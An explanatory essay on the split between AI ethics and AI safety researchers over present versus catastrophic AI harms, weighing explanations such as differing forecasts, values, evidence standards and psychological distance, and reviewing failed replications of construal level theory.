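# Why experts disagree about present and future harms of AI: psychological distance and other explanations

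## The dispute over present and future harms of AI

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which harms deserve the most attention. Some prioritize present harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fraud. Others prioritize anticipated catastrophic harms from more capable AI, up to human extinction.

The disagreement is roughly between two research communities. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms, while AI safety focuses on reliability, control and anticipated catastrophic harms. The communities overlap, and a person's membership in one only weakly predicts what they believe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines came to outthink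 people, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The two traditions explain failures differently. If a hiring program marks down women, a safety researcher will tend to ask whether its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher will tend to ask whose past decisions supplied the data and who is responsible for the result.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics has long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. It also found considerable overlap between the two fields, including concerns about transparency and weak governance.

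### The public exchanges of 2023

The split reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It warned of harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. Its central claim was that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

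The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The four disowned the letter within days and replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes more of the reply, which lists the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also objected to the portrayal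 of AI development as a race nobody had chosen, arguing that companies chose it for profit. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, so people with very different expectations could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must also address the damage AI is already doing.

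Critics objected that the extinction warning gave no date. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. An article in Scientific American contrasted the warning with harms already happening, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care.

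In late June, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly (2023), who have each been director or academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote a rebuttal in *Nature and the Machines*. They thought it absurd to think that people cannot worry about two things at once. They argued mainly from a rule in safety engineering that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, which they put at about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the human species.

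That rule is sound, but it doesn't settle the probability. It also doesn't answer what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and concern away from people whom AI is harming now. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collect several versions of this argument in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, for example, holds that research funding and attention are limited. If he is right, research on both kinds of harm can't be fully funded, even if people care about both.

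These statements come from experts, so they are better evidence of expert opinion than a survey of the public would be, but they are still a poor guide to what individual experts believe. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter and heard from 37. A large majority of those who replied did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and may well over-represent signatories who wanted to voice reservations, but the replies still show that a signature is not enough to tell which side of the dispute someone is on.

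Many experts also took both present and future harms seriously. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took the catastrophic risks seriously and argued for discussing present harms too. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, in Princeton, which held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention. Experts who agree that both matter can still disagree about which comes first. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where governments turned away from existential risk, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks while still working to understand existential risk.

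### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

People often describe all this as a quarrel between those who care about the near term and those who care about the long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels run together at least four separate matters:

- when the harm occurs, now or far in the future;
- how capable the AI system is that causes it;
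- how certain and well understood the harm is;
- how large it is.

Each is a matter of degree. They are somewhat related, since anyone looking for the largest harms will probably have to accept some speculation. But a position on one does not determine a position on the others, and treating them as a package leads people to rebut claims their opponents did not make. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example is Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who rejected Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed they would arrive soon. His claim was about the size of the potential harm and the value of starting early.

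An AI arms race fits neither label, because it is near-term by some of the four measures and not by others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how rivalry over AI between powerful states could weaken international cooperation, encourage them to skimp on safety and make armed conflict more likely. A war between great powers could raise the odds of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The harm is "near-term" in capability, because none of this requires AI with human-level intelligence. The rivalry has already begun, but the catastrophe, if it came, might be decades off. The chain of causes is speculative, and the possible loss is as large as any that AI safety researchers discuss. The pause letter cited this paper, but Dori-Hacohen criticised the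 letter, telling Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make existential dangers worse.

"Present harms" and "anticipated catastrophic harms" also each cover a cluster of harms, and the arms race falls between the two. But these terms at least make clear which systems and what size of harm are meant.

### A model of how experts weigh a harm

Risk managers usually define a risk by the probability of an event together with its consequences. Sætra and Danaher apply that definition to AI: they tentatively place bias and discrimination at very high probability and lower impact, and human extinction at low probability and very high impact. To explain why two people would rank those harms differently, the model needs a little more. Let the weight $W$ that a person gives a harm be

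$$W = p \times s \times t \times v$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $s$ is its size if it happens, $t$ is a weight for its date and $v$ is a weight for who suffers it. A person who thinks dates are morally irrelevant sets $t$ at 1 for every harm. Someone who counts later harms for less sets it lower for those. There is also a condition. The harm enters the calculation only if the evidence for it passes that person's evidence standard, meaning the kind and amount of evidence the person requires before believing or acting on a claim.

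This example compares two harms using invented numbers. In the first, a benefits agency's software is wrongly cutting off poor families. This present harm is certain ($p = 1$) and has a size of 10. The second is a future catastrophe with a size of 1,000. Expert A gives the catastrophe a probability of 5% and uses a neutral weight of 1 throughout. Each of the other experts differs from A on only one item.

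| Expert | Sole difference from A | Present harm | Catastrophe | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 × 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 0.05 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 = 50 | Catastrophe |
| B | probability of catastrophe is 0.5% | 10 | 0.005 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 = 5 | Present harm |
| C | size of catastrophe is 100 | 10 | 0.05 × 100 × 1 × 1 = 5 | Present harm |
| D | date weight for the later harm is 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 | Present harm |
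| E | weight for harm to the poor families is 6 | 1 × 10 × 1 × 6 = 60 | 50 | Present harm |
| F | accepts only documented harms | 10 | not counted | Present harm |

Experts B to F could all sign the same reply to the pause letter for different reasons, and readers can't tell those reasons from their ranking alone. The reasons matter because each expert has a different crux, a question whose answer would change what they believe. A convincing forecast that put the probability of catastrophe at 5% would lead B to adopt A's ranking. It would not change the ranking of D, who already accepts the 5%, or of E, who disagrees with A about what society owes to people who are badly off.

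Under Price and Connelly's rule, with neutral weights in the model, a catastrophe of size 1,000 outranks the present harm once its probability exceeds 1%. If its size is 100,000, the threshold drops to 0.01%. People who assign a very large size to extinction therefore need only a very small probability to conclude that it outranks the present harm, and much of the argument is then about whether the evidence can support such a small estimate at all.

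The model leaves out some real disagreements, including whether anyone can do something about a harm and whether people trust the person proposing the calculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They interpret this as doubt that work on the problem could be productive yet. Someone could share that doubt and still give the harm a heavy weight. A deeper objection is that weighing risks in this way is itself a political act, because the choice of which risks to consider favours some people's interests and some versions of the future. Sætra and Danaher, who report that some critics hold this view, doubt that those who see a sinister agenda behind talk of extinction would ever sit down to agree on a risk matrix.

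### Five explanations of the split

Three of the explanations correspond to particular parts of the model. The simplest is that experts disagree about what AI will be able to do and what will follow, which changes the probability they assign to a harm and sometimes its size. Concerned and sceptical forecasters give very different probabilities. Another explanation is that experts hold different values, which affect how much weight they give to when a harm occurs and who suffers it. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention both kinds of value, a special obligation to people alive today and a duty to help the worst off first. The third is that experts apply different standards of evidence, so one expert counts a harm that another leaves out entirely.

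The other two explanations could affect every term. Separate research communities could sustain differences over any of them, because people who train, publish and look for work among like-minded colleagues seldom hear their estimates challenged. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Psychological distance is how remote something feels from oneself in time, space, social similarity or likelihood. It could also bias any term, for instance by making a remote catastrophe seem smaller or less probable than the evidence suggests. A safety researcher may suspect that colleagues neglect extinction because it feels far off, while Mitchell's remark about privilege suggests that present harms are easy to overlook for people who live at a comfortable distance from those who suffer them.

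## The psychological distance explanation

Construal level theory is the most developed account of how psychological distance affects judgement. It holds that people think more abstractly about things further from their own experience. A construal is the way someone represents a thing in their mind. The psychologists Trope and Liberman worked out the theory for distance in time in *Temporal Construal* (2003), then extended it to the other three distances (space, social similarity and likelihood) in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010).

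### Why distance should make thinking more abstract

A concrete construal keeps the details of a thing, while an abstract one keeps only what seems essential. For example, thinking of a cellular phone as a communication device drops its size but keeps its function. Trope and Liberman give two ways to tell which features are more abstract. First, changing a more abstract feature changes the thing more. A guest lecture becomes a different lecture if the speaker changes, but not if the room does. Second, details depend on essentials more than the reverse. A student cares where the lecture is only if the topic is interesting, but cares about the topic wherever the lecture is.

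Abstraction should increase with distance because abstract features change less. A plan to contact a friend next year will work in almost any circumstances, whereas a plan to e-mail her fails if there is no internet connection that day. Likewise, more people own some communication device than own a cell phone, so the broader category is more useful for thinking about strangers.

Thinking abstractly about remote things is reasonable when their details are unknown or could change. But Trope and Liberman claim that people keep doing it even when they know the details and the details won't change. Even if students know a lecture's room months ahead, for example, the theory predicts that they will ignore the room's quality until the date gets close. The claim matters for the AI dispute because, if it is right, two people with the same information about a harm could judge it differently only because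 one of them feels further away from it.

The theory also treats the four distances as versions of one thing. In a 2007 experiment, Bar-Anan and colleagues showed people landscape photographs with an arrow pointing to a near or far spot. The arrow contained a word such as "tomorrow" or "year", "we" or "others", "sure" or "maybe". People responded faster when the word matched the spot's distance, for instance when "others" or "maybe" appeared in an arrow pointing far away. By this logic, a researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely might also feel that it is further off in time and would mostly affect other people.

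### How psychologists measured abstraction

The most widely used measure is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. Each item names an everyday action and offers two descriptions of it. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The first describes how a person locks a door and the second describes why, so "securing the house" counts as the more abstract answer. A person's score is the number of "why" answers.

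Liberman and Trope used 19 such items in a 1998 experiment. Some participants imagined doing each thing tomorrow, and others imagined doing it sometime next year. The next-year group chose more of the "why" descriptions, and the two group averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the next-year group chose more "why" descriptions than about 82% of the tomorrow group.

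Fujita and colleagues (2006) varied place instead of time and found a d of 0.55 with 68 participants. With so few participants, the estimate is imprecise. Assuming two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 1. In another of their experiments, New York University students watched a video and described what they saw. They used more abstract language if they believed it was set at the university's campus in Florence than if they believed it was set in Manhattan. Both effect sizes come from *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), which also reports a much larger attempt to repeat the two questionnaire experiments. That attempt found effects close to zero.

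Likelihood seemed to work the same way. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006) told people they had either a 95% or a 5% chance of taking a picture test later in the session, then gave them practice items. The task was to recognise an object from scattered fragments, which requires seeing the whole and ignoring the parts. People who were told they had a 5% chance did better on the practice items.

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 experiments from 106 papers. On average, distance raised abstraction by 0.475 standard deviations. Its average effect on the judgements and choices that are supposed to follow from abstraction was 0.526 standard deviations. Effects were no larger in laboratories run by people who had trained with Trope or Liberman than in independent ones, which counts in the theory's favour.

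Journals prefer positive results, however, so some studies with weak or null results were probably never published. Soderberg and colleagues applied a standard correction that estimates how many such studies are missing and adds them back, which cut the two averages to 0.299 and 0.383. They thought the uncorrected figures were probably closer to the truth, because unreliable questionnaires push estimates down while selective publication pushes them up. That is a reasonable guess, but the two errors may not cancel out.

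Even the uncorrected figures would be hard to apply to AI. Nearly all the experiments on time compared dates less than a year apart, while arguments about AI catastrophe often concern events decades away. Soderberg and colleagues also excluded experiments that varied two distances together, so their averages can't show what happens when a harm is remote in several ways at once. Trope and Liberman called that question unexplored, but suggested that a second kind of distance might add little once something is already remote in one way. None of these experiments tested AI researchers on AI, and the participants were mostly students and members of the public.

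### From feasibility to desirability

The part of the theory most relevant to the AI dispute is about what people consider when they make choices. An outcome's desirability is part of the "why" of an action, and its feasibility is part of the "how". Distance should therefore make people care more about desirability and less about feasibility.

Liberman and Trope tested this on psychology students at Tel Aviv University who had to choose real course assignments. Some topics were interesting (romantic love) and some were dull (the history of social psychology). The reading was either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Students had a week for each of two assignments, one starting immediately and the other nine weeks later. For the immediate assignment, they gave up an interesting topic to get an easy text, and for the later one they did the reverse.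 In another study, students planned 67.5 hours of activities for the following week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away.

Gambling experiments extended the idea to probability, where it matters most for catastrophic risk. Sagristano and colleagues (2002) asked people to bid for bets to be played that day or two months later. Bets within a set had the same expected value, so a $4 set might include a 90% chance of about $4.44 and a 10% chance of $40. People bid most for the likely small prizes when the bets were that day, but most for the unlikely large ones when the bets were two months away. Trope and Liberman conclude that with greater distance, people give less weight to an outcome's probability and more to its size.

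### Applying the theory to AI experts

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a shop thief. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times later that year. An advocate of the distance explanation would compare his arrest with human extinction caused by a future AI system.

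| Distance | The wrongful arrest | Extinction by a future system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | already happened | years or decades away, if ever |
| Place | a driveway in a Detroit suburb | everywhere, so nowhere in particular |
| Social | one man, with a name and a family | billions of people, most of them strangers |
| Likelihood | certain | uncertain and disputed |

According to this explanation, an expert pictures the arrest concretely, as handcuffs and frightened children, because it is close on all four distances. The expert thinks of extinction in more general terms, such as "loss of control", because it is far on most of them. How concretely the expert pictures each harm then affects how much weight they give it, and so which harm they put first.

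Psychological distance is measured from the person judging, so the table's classifications may not hold for everyone. The arrest is socially close only to someone who can imagine being in Williams's place. It may be quite remote for a researcher on another continent who has never feared the police, which is roughly Mitchell's point about privilege. Extinction would include that researcher and everyone they love, so it is socially near in one respect. It also won't seem very far off in time to a researcher who expects dangerous systems within five years.

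The two research communities also don't divide neatly into concrete and abstract thinkers. AI ethics draws on critical theory, and many of its authors write about power and injustice in very general terms, while much of AI safety is detailed engineering. The experiments also differ from this case because they held the event constant and changed its distance. A wrongful arrest and human extinction are different events, and people could weigh them differently for many reasons besides distance.

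### Weaker feeling or stronger principle

Even if experts do picture catastrophe more abstractly, it isn't clear whether that should make them worry about it less or more.

The argument that psychological distance reduces worry rests mainly on emotion. In a 2006 article, "Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk", the psychologist Elke Weber asked why global warming did not frighten people. She argued that worry drives people to take precautions and comes largely from personal experience. Few people had then noticed serious effects of warming in their own lives. They knew the danger through statistics about a delayed and abstract harm, which seldom produce a gut reaction. Nobody has experienced extinction, so her argument should apply to it even more strongly. But Weber was explaining the indifference of citizens and governments, and researchers who spend their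 careers on a risk may not need a gut reaction to take it seriously.

Abstraction may also make an event seem less likely. Trope and Liberman describe an experiment in which some people named the category that an object such as a table or a book belongs to, while others named an example of the object. Those who named categories, and so were thinking abstractly, then judged a series of events to be less probable than the others did.

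The same theory also gives reasons to expect more worry about distant harms. If distance makes people give less weight to an outcome's probability and more to its size, an unlikely catastrophe should worry them more when it is far away. Trope and Liberman also note that some acts seem worse when described abstractly. "Cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", so they predict that the act will seem more objectionable from a distance. In one experiment they review, people expected a bad day a year from now to be worse than a bad day tomorrow.

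Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used this research to criticise how people think about the distant future. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a 2008 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguished "near" thinking, which is practical and attentive to detail, from "far" thinking. He argued that people in far mode are overconfident, rely on broad trends and loose theories, neglect feasibility, and take chances for the sake of grand symbolic values. A sceptic could say that AI safety researchers are in far mode when they reason from general principles to human extinction. Hanson's account suggests that they would then worry too much, whereas Weber's suggests that people worry too little about remote dangers. Hanson was interpreting other people's experiments, so his account is a hypothesis about futurists with no direct evidence from them.

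A small formula shows why the theory allows both results. Let $H$ be the concern that a harm arouses when a person thinks of it abstractly, $L$ the concern that its concrete details arouse, and $k$ the share of attention that goes to the abstract version. Total concern is then

$$C = kH + (1-k)L = L + k(H - L)$$

Trope and Liberman state the same idea in words when they discuss how attractive an option is. They say that distance moves the option's overall value towards its abstract value. So $k$ grows with distance, and concern grows with distance if $H$ is larger than $L$ and shrinks if $H$ is smaller.

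The same increase in distance can raise one researcher's concern and lower another's, as an example with invented numbers shows. One researcher finds the phrase "the end of humanity" appalling ($H = 9$) but finds every detailed scenario clumsy ($L = 3$). If distance raises $k$ from 0.2 to 0.8, this researcher's concern rises from 4.2 to 7.8. Another researcher thinks "AI doomsday" sounds like a film plot ($H = 3$) but is alarmed by a step-by-step account of an AI system helping someone release a virus ($L = 9$). The same change in $k$ lowers this researcher's concern from 7.8 to 4.2.

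Emotion also leaves the direction of the effect unclear. Trope and Liberman think that feelings usually attach to concrete details, which fits Weber's argument. But they also report an experiment in which people chose between a funny film and an informative one. When the goal was to get into a good mood, the funny film became more appealing with distance, because amusement was then the purpose of watching. They warn that amusement is a mild feeling and that the result may differ for stronger ones. Still, if dread is central to what extinction means to someone, distance might preserve that dread.

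### What an advocate would have to add

Construal level theory does not explain why 2045 might feel more remote to one researcher than to another in the same office, since both are the same number of years from it. Their daily work might explain the difference. Someone who spends the week testing whether AI models deceive their users may find it easier to picture catastrophe, while someone who interviews people wrongly denied benefits may find it easier to picture present harm. But researchers presumably choose their work partly because they already think the harm is important. Felt closeness could then be a result of their priorities, and a correlation between the two in a survey would not show which came first.

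Likelihood raises a separate difficulty because it is one of the four psychological distances. An expert who gives catastrophe a 0.5% chance is by definition further from it than one who gives it 5%, and will usually be less concerned. Calling that difference in concern an effect of psychological distance would only rename a disagreement about forecasts. Advocates of the distance explanation have to measure how remote the harm feels to experts separately from the probability and date they give it, then compare experts who gave the same probability and date.

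The advocate must also predict a direction before seeing the results. One way would be to ask researchers how much a one-sentence statement of a catastrophe worries them, and how much a detailed scenario does. Their answers would give rough values for $H$ and $L$, which yield a prediction for each person.

An experiment could then give AI researchers a catastrophe with a fixed probability, date and death toll, and randomly vary only whether it begins in their own city or on another continent. All of them should describe the distant version more abstractly. Those who had found the detailed scenario more worrying should rank the distant version lower against present harms, while those who had found the one-sentence statement more worrying should rank it higher. If location changed the rankings but not the descriptions, distance would matter for some reason other than abstraction. If location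 changed the rankings only slightly, distance might have a real effect but explain very little of a split as wide as the one between signatories and critics of the 2023 letters.

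## Tests of the psychological distance explanation

The psychological distance explanation depends on two claims, that distance makes people think more abstractly and that abstract thinking changes how much a harm worries them. Psychologists have tested the first claim on a large scale and found almost no effect. Climate researchers have tested the two together by making a danger feel closer and checking whether people cared more about it. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, and almost all the participants were students or members of the public.

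### Seventy-eight laboratories repeat the experiments

In April 2026 Calderon and colleagues published four experiments that 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions had run on 11,775 people. The project was a registered report, which means reviewers examined the plan before data collection began. The team also wrote its main analysis code in advance, so nobody could choose the analysis that gave the most favorable results. The average participant was 21.6 years old and most of the laboratories gave course credit, so the results are mainly about students.

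Participants chose between a "how" and a "why" description of everyday actions, using items from the Behavior Identification Form. Two experiments closely followed the original studies on time and space, using materials supplied by the original researchers. The team found no suitable original studies for social distance or likelihood, so it designed new experiments on the same pattern. In the social distance experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might picture the actions being done by Hannah, who was 26 and had similar interests, or by Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her.

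| Distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | New effect (d, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | a new home near the participant's own city, or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | a similar person, or a dissimilar one | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | a friend with a 95% chance of moving house, or a 5% chance | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

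A positive figure means that distance made people think more abstractly, as construal level theory predicts. Only distance in time had a clear effect in that direction, and it was 9% of the size of the original effect. People who imagined doing things next year chose an average of 9.41 "why" descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The effect was also inconsistent across the 19 items, with five showing a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction.

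How could earlier experiments have found so much more? Mostly, it seems, by being small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ with two equal groups, an experiment needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{31.4}{d^2}$$

participants, where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% test of significance and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For an effect of 0.08 that is about 4,900 people. The median earlier experiment had 70. An experiment that small will usually miss an effect of 0.08, and if it does find one, it will have overestimated it many times over. Journals that prefer positive results then publish the overestimates.

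### A questionnaire on which abstract answers sound better

Social distance had the largest effect of the four, but its direction was opposite to the prediction. People described the actions of someone like themselves more abstractly than those of someone unlike them.

A reviewer had foreseen the likely reason, which is that the abstract answers on this questionnaire often sound more positive than the concrete ones. For example, "securing the house" sounds more admirable than "putting a key in the lock". When Calderon and colleagues asked 302 people to compare the paired descriptions, the participants rated the abstract ones as more positive by 0.75 standard deviations. Someone who wants to speak well of a similar person will therefore tend to pick abstract answers because they sound better, rather than because they are abstract.

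The team corrected for this with a model of each answer:

$$\text{log-odds of an abstract answer} = a + bD + cV + eDV$$

$D$ is 1 in the far condition and 0 in the near one, and $V$ is how much better the abstract answer sounds, in standard deviations. The effect of distance on an item, in log-odds (a rescaled probability), is $b + eV$. For social distance, the team estimated $b$ at 0.01 and $e$ at −0.34. If the two answers sound equally good ($V = 0$), the effect is only 0.01, which converts to a d of 0.006. If the abstract answer sounds one standard deviation better, the effect is 0.01 − 0.34 = −0.33, so the reversed result came from people choosing more flattering answers for Hannah.

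The same correction raised the effect of time from 0.08 to 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.19, which is the best result for the theory in the whole project. However, the corrected figure is an estimate for items on which neither answer sounds better, and there were few of those. They are at one end of the range of $V$, which ran from −0.05 to 1.51 across the items. For space and likelihood, the effects after accounting for valence were both 0.03.

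### The earlier literature under re-examination

The new results are much smaller than both the average of 0.475 that Soderberg and colleagues found in earlier experiments and the 0.299 they got after correcting for unpublished studies. In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a different correction, which averages over many statistical models and gives more weight to those that fit better. The models include some with no effect and some in which journals filtered out weak results. Calderon and colleagues report that this put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero. Maier's team also found far more positive results than experiments of that size should produce. For instance, if each of 100 experiments has a 30% chance of detecting an effect, about 30 should succeed. If 90 do, failures are probably missing or some successes came from flexible analysis.

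Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, once through its starting assumptions about how large real effects are and again through the weight it gives to models with no effect. Maier's reanalysis therefore couldn't show by itself that the true effect is zero. Two reasonable corrections of the same data gave 0.299 and roughly zero, and the difference mainly shows how much such corrections depend on their assumptions. The multilab experiments didn't need correction because the team was going to publish whatever it found, and their results are much closer to Maier's estimate than to 0.299.

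All four of those experiments used the same questionnaire, so the theory could in principle fail on that questionnaire but otherwise be sound. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, makes that less likely. The team randomly selected 20 published construal level studies and repeated them with samples 2.5 times as large, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2 at most.

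### The defenders' objections

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, defends the theory by citing recent large, preregistered studies that found the effect and arguing that the multilab project fell short of established standards in several ways. The replicators do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper reports enough checks to assess most of the objections.

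One objection is that many participants weren't paying attention, and indeed 17.4% of them (21.5% in the time experiment) couldn't correctly identify the situation they had been told to imagine. With these people removed, the effect of time was still 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. A single question won't catch every inattentive participant, but inattention would have to be very common to explain the result. If attentive people showed the original effect of 0.92 and inattentive people showed none, about 91% of participants would have to be inattentive to bring the average down to 0.08. If attentive people showed the more modest effect of 0.299, the figure would be about 73%.

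The commentary also criticises the translations and the inclusion of people who were not native speakers of the language they were tested in. The laboratories checked each translation by having independent translators translate it back into the original language. Across 15 languages and 27 countries and regions, the team found no sign that the effect depended on language or location. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, the effect should have shown up in the laboratories that used the English originals. The paper doesn't compare native with non-native speakers, so that objection remains unanswered. But by the same arithmetic as for attention, non-native speakers would have to make up most of the sample to hide a large effect.

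According to the commentary, some of the manipulations of distance were confusing or weak, and the checks on them did not test the actual manipulations. The team had asked participants how near or distant something felt, such as an event taking place tomorrow. Participants rated the far versions as more distant by 0.98 to 1.98 standard deviations, which is a large difference. But each person answered about an experiment they had not taken part in. The team did this so that answers wouldn't depend on memory or on earlier responses, but it means the checks can't show whether people kept the distance in mind while filling in the questionnaire. Someone choosing between two descriptions of painting a room may have forgotten whether the painting was to happen tomorrow or next year. This is probably the best of the objections. However, it would count equally against the original experiment on time,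 which used almost the same wording and reported an effect of 0.92. Laboratories where the manipulation felt stronger also did not find larger effects.

The commentary is right about valence, at least for social distance, and the team's correction agrees with it. The correction removes a result that contradicted the theory but doesn't provide one that supports it.

Finally, the commentary reports a reanalysis of part of the data and a new experiment, which both show an effect of time on abstraction. This is compatible with the multilab results, which also show a small effect. The dispute is over the size of the effect, which matters for whether psychological distance can explain a deep disagreement among experts.

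The replicators acknowledge some limits. Their questionnaire measures only one kind of abstraction, the difference between why and how, and a revised version may detect larger effects of time. They also followed Liberman's advice to leave out perceptual tests, such as the one with scattered picture fragments. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, recommends that psychologists treat results like these as a reason to revise a theory instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. That's fair, and a revised theory might specify when distance matters. For now, though, only the current version is available to explain why AI researchers disagree.

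By a rough calculation, the measured effect of distance would raise a researcher's concern about AI only slightly. In the formula $C = kH + (1-k)L$, distance works by raising $k$, the share of attention on the abstract version of a harm. In the multilab experiment on time, distance raised the share of abstract answers from 47.8% to 49.5%. If that share stands in for $k$, distance raised $k$ by 0.017. For the researcher who is appalled by "the end of humanity" ($H = 9$) but unmoved by detailed scenarios ($L = 3$), concern rises by 0.017 × 6, or about 0.1 points, compared with 3.6 points when $k$ went from 0.2 to 0.8. The true shift could be larger, since everyday chores next year are a poor substitute for a catastrophe in 2060, but nobody has shown that it is.

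### Climate change, where distance was supposed to explain inaction

Distance could still affect concern in some way other than through abstraction. Climate change is the best case to examine because researchers have measured people's concern and behaviour directly.

The older view was that people neglect climate change because they see it as a threat to other places in the future. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which public concern was lower when climate change felt more distant. Advice to present the problem as local and immediate spread widely, and even a handbook for members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stated that the public saw it as remote.

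van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this. Most people in opinion polls already thought that climate change was happening now and close to home. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, gives some of the figures: in one poll, 82% of European respondents, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said that it was affecting their everyday lives. The wording matters, since only 21% in a British poll thought that it had already affected them significantly. Part of the belief in a distant public came from misreading. Grist describes a 2011 paper, cited more than 1,300 times, that found more than half of British respondents expecting to see effects where they lived. Other writers often cite it as having found the opposite.

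This part of the review doesn't carry over to AI, because most people may feel that climate change is near and still feel that extinction by a future AI system is very far away. The review's other findings are more useful because they concern how felt distance relates to action. Some studies found that people who saw climate change as more distant did less about it, others found no relationship, and a few found the reverse. In one case that Reynolds describes, people who expected climate change to harm society severely but themselves only mildly strongly supported climate policies, especially if they thought that developing countries would suffer most. That complicates Margaret Mitchell's remark about privilege, since some people at a comfortable distance from a harm strongly support action against it.

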